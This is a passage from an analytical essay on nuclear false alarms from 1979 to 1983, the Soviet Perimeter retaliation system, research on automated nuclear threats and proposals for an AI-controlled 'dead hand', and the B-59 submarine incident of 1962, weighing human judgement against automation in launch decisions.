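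A land-based Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could take much less. On 3 October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the warning call at four in the morning. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute.

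### Test data on a live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. In a memo preserved in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that the display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The missiles came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live display.

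Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display had all the signs of an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. But within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches, and that the radars showed none of the submarine missiles on the display. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Either way, there was plenty of time left before a land-based missile could arrive, though perhaps not before one from a submarine could.

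NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown had reason to reassure Carter, but his denial is specific and dates from the same month, so it is probably the better evidence.

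According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software on its main warning computers when a simulated attack crossed into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. This account disputes newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get one because of a "lack of funds".

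Brown assured Carter that a new rule against connecting test computers without warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records two the following March. On 5 March a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, staff at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data again went out as real. Officers recognised both errors at once. For the second test, everybody involved had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open telephone line. These new precautions made the error much easier to catch, though they did not prevent it.

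### The 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in a computer that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false numbers, and NORAD could not see what the other posts were receiving.

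The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the Maryland centre's showed 9,000, both for about six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown described to Carter a longer sequence on 3 June. At about 2:26 in the morning, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and within seconds the count jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no launches, but in less than two minutes SAC's duty controller had ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

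Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks shown differed from post to post.

The alarm lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for more than three hours. The president's airborne command post had also taxied into position for take-off but stayed on the ground.

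The warning may also have come close to reaching Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely because it better fits the hour and the 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen.

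On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. Engineers had added software to intercept the error, but it did not work. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the Maryland centre's showed 2,020. NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the displays, and there was no threat assessment conference. SAC started its bombers' engines again anyway and took 17 minutes to end the alert. Its controllers had good reason to doubt the warning by then, but they were under instructions to alert the aircraft at any sign of attack, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape.

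### Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow that monitored Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system. The system reported five missiles launched from the United States. bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident* repeats the usual explanation that a satellite registered sunlight as missile launches.

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were tense. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was also preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). Petrov's orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm.

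Petrov thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and he did not trust the satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes, but the radar could not have detected missiles until minutes after the satellites did. At first, then, the lack of radar detections was very weak evidence of a false alarm, and Petrov had to rely on his beliefs about American strategy and Soviet engineering. It is unclear how many minutes he had. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but his superiors would have wanted most of that time for themselves.

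Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), which reproduces an interview with Petrov, reports that an automatic alert went to the general staff because the system showed more than one missile. If so, his superiors already had the warning, and Petrov could only tell them whether to believe it.

Calling Petrov the man who saved the world, as many do, probably overstates his role. If he had reported the warning as real, generals and political leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and radar would soon have contradicted the satellites. The Soviet Union had also organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, not to launch on warning. Petrov removed a serious danger at an early stage, but it is hard to say how likely war would have been without him.

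### What the alarms say about human checking

For supporters of the human-decision view, these incidents are some of the strongest evidence available. The machines falsely warned of missile attacks, and people with authority to question the warnings did so. Brown drew the same conclusion in 1979, telling Carter that the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater likewise thought that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war in June 1980. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

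But people had also helped make the errors possible. They had tested software on the computers used to detect a real attack, and had designed a routine line check that looked like an attack warning except for the zeros in its missile count. GAO judged the November and June failures preventable. Soviet officials put Oko into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). All this supports the human-decision view as an account of blame, but the careful officers came from the same institutions that made these careless arrangements.

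Supporters of the system view can point to the line check, which was meant to make the system more reliable but created a new way for it to fail, as Perrow would have predicted. Scott Sagan, who studied these alarms for *The Limits of Safety*, complains that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and so avoided asking what was wrong with the organisation.

The alarms also differ in what they suggest about *m*, the missed-error rate. In November 1979 the false attack was realistic, and officers recognised it as false because two kinds of sensor contradicted it. That suggests a low *m* when independent evidence is available and clear. Wright points out that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had been down or if the radars had detected an unrelated launch. Such a coincidence is plausible. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine force launched four missiles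 in training. This led to a threat assessment conference because one of them appeared to be heading towards the United States. If that launch had happened during the November alarm, the radars might have seemed to confirm the false attack.

The June 1980 errors were easier to catch. Almost anyone would doubt a display on which 220 missiles had already landed without destroying anything. Even so, SAC first acted on the warning both times. Its precaution was reversible, and SAC would have taken it even if the controller had serious doubts, but it could have alarmed the Soviet Union. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, an unnamed US defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

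Petrov's case is the most impressive, but it is also the least reassuring because he caught the error before he had much independent evidence, so the result depended heavily on who was on duty. Russia Matters describes him as a software engineer and deputy head of the department that dealt with the system's algorithms, who worked regular shifts in the bunker to keep up with how it behaved. Like the Patriot crews who held fire, Petrov knew how the system could go wrong. An officer who knew only the procedures might have followed them. The error was also one that Petrov's reasoning could catch. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles, his main argument against the warning would not have applied. If an American crew had launched five missiles without authority, the same argument would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

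### Why three successes are not enough

People caught all three false alarms, but three is a very small sample. If *m* were 50%, people would still catch three independent errors in a row one time in eight. By the usual statistical standard, three successes rule out only values of *m* above about 63%. Showing that *m* was below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Counting the alarms of 3 and 6 June separately adds little evidence, because the same chip caused both and the operators had been through the first one three days earlier.

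Defenders of the human check could reply that this counts only the famous cases. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America, and none led to a launch. If all of those were machine errors, they would put *m* below about 2%. But many were held because sensors had correctly detected something that only resembled an attack, and most were probably easy to dismiss. They also took place in peacetime, so they are weak evidence of how officers would handle a persuasive false alarm during a war or a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962.

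The record is also incomplete in a way that more research cannot fully correct. If people had failed to catch a false alarm and launched a nuclear attack, there might be no archive and nobody to read it. Suppose *m* is 1% in one group of worlds and 50% in another. If a single failure is enough to end the record, surviving historians in both groups will find that people caught every false alarm. Fewer historians survive in the second group, so a clean record is still some evidence that *m* is low, but philosophers disagree about how strong that evidence is. A smaller nuclear war would leave witnesses, which makes the problem less severe.

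Minor faults are missing because, before June 1980, NORAD did not record when a computer or communications device sent out false information. Its staff told Hart and Goldwater that this happened perhaps two or three times a year. People evidently caught those errors too, so including them would make the human record of catching errors look better. But we don't know what appeared on the screens or how long anyone believed it, so we cannot tell whether people showed good judgment or the errors passed too quickly for anyone to take them seriously.

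The alarms provide no evidence about *h*, the human-added error rate, because the machine was wrong each time. A commander who attacked without a false warning would not appear in this record.

### Repairs

Several of the American repairs fit the system view, because they made errors less likely to occur or spread, no matter who was on duty. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million. It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it, and a display of what it was sending to the other posts. It also removed the missile counts from the routine message that checked the lines. This last change was probably the best, because a broken chip could still garble the message but could no longer make it look like an attack.

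The changes in procedure fit the human-decision view better. In June 1980 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to move forces or raise their readiness because of computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. A command history published by the National Security Archive records the order. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the aircraft. The command posts also kept a telephone line open to one another so they could quickly check whether they were all seeing the same thing. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who would respond to it.

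These rules gave people a better check to perform and also loosened the connection between the computer and the bombers, as Perrow's theory would recommend. The rules depend on the second source being independent of the first. Horowitz and colleagues warn that badly designed automation could make early-warning systems harder for their users to understand. If planners use AI to merge satellite and radar data before an officer sees them, comparing two screens may no longer reveal a mistake.

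Checking a warning is also risky, because an attack from submarines might leave only minutes to act. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had dealt well with stray data could have recognised a real attack that came just after it. A rule that makes officers less likely to believe a false warning may also make them doubt a real one. Soviet planners were less willing to depend on people having time to decide, and in the 1980s they developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliation.

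Purchasing, which Jeffrey Ding blames for several military accidents, is harder to link to these false alarms. Hart and Goldwater complained that the government bought warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers. GAO found no link between those rules and the alarms, which it blamed on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. But it also found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD, over its protests, use standard military computers that were inadequate for its work. GAO found too that eight contractors and four contract offices shared the project. The system was five years late by 1981.

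The repairs also took time. GAO (1985) told Congress that the system still used incompatible computers and that the central command post would not have an uninterruptible power supply until that November. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* describes a later military unit dedicated to preventing a repeat of the 1979 mistake. By July 1980, Brown had stopped promising that the problem was gone. He told Carter that month that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside this news. Brown also told him that some unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

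## Perimeter and the decision to automate nuclear retaliation

In the 1970s Soviet engineers began designing a system that could order a nuclear counter-attack after an American strike had killed the Soviet leaders. Its official name was Perimeter, but many people call it the Dead Hand. Petrov and his American counterparts had to judge whether a warning was true, whereas Perimeter was meant for a war in which the people who normally make that judgement might already be dead.

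Soviet leaders feared decapitation, an attack that destroys a country's leadership before it can order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of Perimeter, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the US defence department, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Kataev thought the Pershings could only be meant to strike the leadership in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles were beyond their range.

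### How Perimeter worked

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from retired Soviet officers and engineers. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an article for The New York Times, drew on interviews with people who had designed and operated the system, and US officials confirmed key details. Together with later accounts, it suggests the following sequence:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching missiles. Until it arrives, the system cannot fire anything.
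2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure.
3. The system tests whether it can still reach the general staff. If it can, and no further signs of attack appear for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down, according to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a wiki page.
4. If contact has gone, launch authority passes to the duty officers in a deep, spherical concrete bunker. Hoffman's book, which Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes, has these officers launching the command rockets.
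5. The command rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit launch orders. The surviving nuclear missiles then fire without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet Union tested the last step of Perimeter on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. US intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and at first looked like an ordinary test. The exercise is good evidence that the command rockets worked, but it does not show whether a person or a machine would have ordered them to launch in a war.

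### Whether a person had to approve the launch

The witnesses disagree about whether the sensors could set off the command rockets by themselves. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines and colleagues that they could. "There was no need for anyone to push a button," he said. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the sensor trigger, told them that it "was never realized". According to Surikov, the chief of the general staff, Marshal Akhromeev, had rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin himself.

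A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, had spent 26 years on the general staff. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he confirmed that the Soviet Union had built the command missiles. He first said that they responded to ground shocks from a massive strike, which sounds automatic. A little later he said that the general staff had considered full automation and rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

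Blair's account falls between these versions. He describes a small team who carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest of the system ran automatically. Most likely, engineers designed a fully automatic trigger, the general staff rejected it, and the system that entered service kept people in the last step. Surikov's testimony is especially credible because he was admitting that his own design had not been approved. But all these men were recalling secret work years later, and Korobushin's interview survives only as a summary from notes.

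If that reading is right, Perimeter supports the human-decision view. The Soviet general staff had good reason to fear a surprise attack, yet it rejected a machine that could retaliate alone as too dangerous. Danilevich recalled that flocks of geese had caused false warnings, so the planners knew that machines could make mistakes.

The officers in the bunker may still have been a weak check. They would have had orders, evidence of nuclear explosions and no contact with anyone who could tell them more. They could have refused to launch, but they probably could not have found out that they should. An officer whose only task is to carry out the last step is in the loop but provides very little oversight.

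The system's other safeguards were also less independent than they seem. Suppose that in a given crisis there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a misleading sign of nuclear attack and a one-in-100 chance of losing contact with the general staff. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide in one crisis in 100,000. But a single accidental explosion of a warhead near Moscow could both shake the ground and cut the telephone lines, so the chance of both happening together might be much closer to one in 1,000. Danilevich's account implies that the system required many explosions, which would reduce this danger.

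Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system. Korobushin replied that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. His reply addresses most of the concern about accidents in peacetime, but it is less reassuring about accidents in a crisis, when soldiers are moving warheads and communications are most likely to fail.

### A reason to wait

Perimeter's builders argued that it made a mistaken launch less likely. Korobushin's timetable explains why. Soviet satellites could detect an American attack about 30 minutes before the missiles arrived, but officers did not consider it confirmed until radar picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order from Moscow needed 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. The leaders therefore had a little over ten minutes to decide. They risked losing the ability to retaliate if they waited during a real attack,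 and starting a nuclear war if they fired on a false warning.

With Perimeter, a leader who doubted a warning of an attack could switch the system on and wait. Retaliation would follow only if warheads landed, but it would then go ahead even if the leader was dead. In an interview reproduced in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system, said it removed "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, which includes a passage from the same article, quotes another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, as saying the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

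Automating the response to an attack that has already happened is much safer than automating the response to a warning. Perimeter responded to explosions, whereas the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 came from test data, a faulty chip and sunlight, none of which could have met its conditions.

There is no evidence, though, that any Soviet leader ever waited because of Perimeter, and its builders naturally prefer the most favorable account of its purpose. The Soviet Union also kept the ability to launch on warning. Korobushin said that its forces had been built around firing before American warheads landed, which conflicts with the common view that Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack first. If he is right, Soviet leaders could still have launched quickly even though Perimeter gave them a reason to wait.

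Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if its purpose was to deter the United States. Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich called the secrecy utter stupidity, since a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. The journalist Thompson (2009) concluded that the system was meant mainly for the Soviet leadership, which would better explain the secrecy. Even James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Thompson that he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Thompson believed in 2009 that the system was still in place at a lower level of alert. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has since described it as improved and working.

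### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Perimeter's builders wanted to be sure of retaliating. A government might also remove human control for a more aggressive reason, to make its threats believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Theorists call this tactic commitment, and it makes a threat more believable because the side making it can no longer back down.

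An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat more credible by removing a leader's ability to back down. A president might lose the nerve to start a nuclear war, but a computer will fire whenever its conditions are met. However, removing the person who might refuse to launch also removes a safeguard against error. Ideally, a leader would want a system that the enemy believes nobody can stop, with a hidden switch to stop it. But the enemy can guess this and will want proof that no switch exists.

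In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025 with Russia holding large parts of the country's east, and Vladimir Putin was still in power. All participants first read a vague threat in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and said that Russia could detect any such attack.

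Participants then read a second version, in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed the line. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system would launch the weapon if Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

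The researchers ran the experiment three times. The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each explicit version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and left out the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. This made the two versions more alike and the test harder. In October 2024 the researchers gave the harder test to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both explicit versions in random order.

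Making the threat explicit had a considerable effect, whether people or an automated system controlled the weapons. In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored a vague threat, compared with 56% for an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia was 54% after the vague threat and 45% after the explicit one. Explicit threats also made the public more hostile to Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons, so they would have disadvantages for a government that made them.

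The additional effect of automation was less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Higher | No significant change |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant change | Lower |
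| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 percentage points | Higher | No significant change |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled version. MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defiance when the threat was automated, although their average answers differed by only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. Their estimates of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat were almost the same, at 39.1% for the automated version and 38.5% for the human-controlled one.

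According to the theory, automation makes people more willing to give in because they find the threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to give in without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that a doomsday machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible but untested, and a small effect in a sample of 117 could also be partly due to chance.

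The public's greater fear of accidents might discourage a government from building such a system. But a government that wants to frighten its opponents may welcome that fear, since brinkmanship depends on the apparent risk of losing control. The MPs did not share the public's fear to any significant degree, perhaps because they assumed that a state would test such a system properly first. That assumption seems optimistic given the Patriot's record.

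The experiment measures how people respond to an automated threat, so it can show that a leader would gain something by making one, but not that a leader would choose to. It also assumes that spies can confirm that the machine is working. A real government would struggle to prove this, because it could change the software in secret. Schwartz and Horowitz think the incentive to automate is somewhat limited because the experiment found no effect on belief among MPs, and they do not recommend that any state automate.

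### What players did in crisis games

War games give some evidence about the people who would make the choice. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a series of games with 580 players. The players came from many countries and included military officers, government officials and academics with relevant experience. Each group acted as the leadership of a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system might have a similar weakness.

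Many groups with a cyber weapon used it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had one also launched a nuclear attack. Groups that feared for their own command system did not rush to strike first. Some wanted to delegate launch authority in advance or automate the launch, so that an enemy could not stop them from retaliating. Schneider and her co-authors considered such delegation and automation a lesser danger than the overconfidence of groups that held a cyber weapon.

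The players chose automation for much the same reason as the Soviet planners, which is some evidence that the motive is not unique to one paranoid government. It is weaker evidence about what heads of government would do, because a player can automate an imaginary arsenal in an afternoon without persuading generals or living with the machine afterwards. The general staff that considered a real automatic trigger apparently refused it.

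### The proposal for an American dead hand

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), argued openly for a similar system in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that the time to make a decision is shrinking, since a hypersonic cruise missile might reach its target in six minutes. They considered three other remedies, each with serious drawbacks: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on strategic warning, and new American missiles close to the enemy, which might push it into arms control. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out.

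The American system Lowther and McGiffin proposed was like Perimeter in that it was meant to guarantee retaliation. But Perimeter was safer because it waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so a false warning could set it off.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described Lowther and McGiffin's idea as giving AI control over the launch button. They reject that description in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). Under their revised plan, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of the relevant choice. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy about the switch. The system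 would then match any attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the chosen response. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and a person would be brought in if they disagreed.

The plan's one real attraction is that presidents would consider their options before an attack, which would probably help them. American presidents do not normally take part in nuclear exercises, so in a real attack they would otherwise have to choose from unfamiliar options in a few minutes. Manual mode would provide the same benefit without automatic launch.

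The case for automatic mode is much weaker. The machine would still have to decide whether a confusing set of signals is an attack, and whether it resembles scenario seven more than scenario four. Requiring several algorithms to agree helps only if they fail in different ways. In 2003, two Patriot batteries confirmed each other's false missile because they had the same kind of radar and software. Algorithms of different design would be better, but they could still all receive the same bad data.

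O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the premise that new weapons have changed the situation so much. Over long distances, a hypersonic glider flies more slowly than an ordinary long-range missile, so it may give leaders more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo threatens ports but could not reach the headquarters of US nuclear forces in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia built most of the new weapons to get past American missile defences, as Putin has said.

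This seems to contradict Singer's claim that gliders could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. Both may be right, because satellites can detect a glider's launch while ground radar may not detect the glider until late in its flight. A president who insists on confirmation from both kinds of sensor, as American officers did in 1979, would have less time to decide than one who trusts the satellites. Gliders therefore leave less time for the check that worked best during the false alarms.

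O'Brien's other main objection is that the data would be unreliable, because an enemy will try to deceive American sensors before a war and destroy them once it begins. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, but a Go program always receives the exact position of the stones. AI has advanced enormously since 2019, and a modern system might well combine uncertain reports better than a tired officer, but it could not recover information that no surviving sensor had collected.

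The proposal also met resistance inside the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that he made an exception for nuclear command (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019).

### Whether a leader would give up the decision

In the June 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, Singer argues that this resistance is close to universal, and attributes it to leaders' vanity, their distrust of rivals, and public opinion. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, so a president who proposed to trust it with nuclear war could expect to lose office. China's command rules reserve the authority to launch for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to keep the launch decision in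 human hands, which Singer thinks was easy because neither had ever considered doing otherwise. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus.

Singer adds that armed forces have little use for AI in a nuclear strike. They need AI to find small, moving targets thousands of times in a campaign, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago.

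This argument does not account for Perimeter. Soviet leaders were authoritarian and reluctant to share power, but they accepted a system that could retaliate without them because it took no power from them while they were alive. A leader who would never let a machine overrule him may still be happy for one to retaliate after he is killed. Perimeter used sensors, radios and rockets and did not need AI, so the lack of nuclear projects among China's requests for military AI is weak evidence about this kind of automation.

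The Soviet case supports Singer on a narrower point. If Akhromeev did reject the automatic trigger, then even under severe pressure the general staff wanted a person to perform the last step. Singer's argument is strong against a leader who lets AI decide whether to start a nuclear war. It is weaker against leaders who would not feel that they had given up the decision, such as one who fears decapitation, or one who adopts Lowther and McGiffin's plan and believes that the machine is only carrying out an earlier order.

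### Nine governments

Singer could be right about almost every leader and the danger could still be considerable, because several governments have the choice. Suppose that each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 5% chance per decade of automating launch. The 5% is purely illustrative. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

At the same rate, the probability that at least one government gives up human control over three decades is about 75%. In its simplest form, the poor-judgement reply is that each government would probably keep a person in control, but more likely than not, at least one eventually would not.

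The historical record gives a lower figure, though a very rough one. The nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a total of about 50 decades, counting each state separately, and Perimeter is the one well-known case. That is a rate of 2% per state per decade, which would make the chance that at least one state automates in a given decade about 17%. Even that may be too high, because it counts Perimeter as automated when people probably controlled the last step. But Soviet officials hid Perimeter for years, and another government may have hidden something similar.

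The states' choices are not independent. If all nine always made the same choice, perhaps because of a treaty, the chance that at least one automated would be only 5%, but if one did, all nine would. A state that automates may also frighten its rivals into copying it, which would leave the chance of a first case at 37% but add others. If each of the remaining eight had a 20% chance of following, an average of 1.6 more would automate.

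A government could also automate launch without causing a disaster. If each automated system had a 1% chance per decade of firing by mistake, again for illustration, the chance of a mistaken launch by any of the nine would be about 0.45% per decade. That chance depends as much on the machine as on how many governments are willing to build it. A system that waits for explosions and needs an officer to act is probably far less likely to fire by mistake than one that acts on a warning. The poor-judgement reply therefore gives people who blame human decisions a reason to care about the machine's design, since one government may build it whatever the others decide.

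Governments can also reduce the motive for automation. Danilevich thought that mobile missiles and submarines had made an automatic trigger unnecessary, because an enemy could not destroy them all and a tenth of the Soviet arsenal would be enough to retaliate. O'Brien suggests sending submarines to sea with sealed instructions for use if the government is destroyed, or giving the president's aircraft more time in the air. Submarines remove much of the fear of decapitation without handing the decision to a computer, but they rely heavily on officers who may be out of contact.

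## Nuclear weapons in human hands: the submarine B-59 and presidential authority

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 apparently called for a nuclear torpedo because he thought that war with the United States had begun. The danger came from human error rather than a computer's, so in the earlier model it falls under *h*, the rate of errors that humans add. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 provide no evidence about this rate. The American launch system has a similar danger, because the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement.

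### What happened on the B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. Their crews endured extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012). By 27 October, American ships and aircraft had found one of the submarines, the B-59, and were dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface. It surfaced that night to recharge its exhausted batteries.

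The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. In a 1997 talk in Moscow, Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, powerful searchlights, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. The lights blinded Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, described what came next in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive. Savitsky thought he was under attack, ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He tried to go below, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order to prepare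 the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it, and the next day the B-59 dived and escaped.

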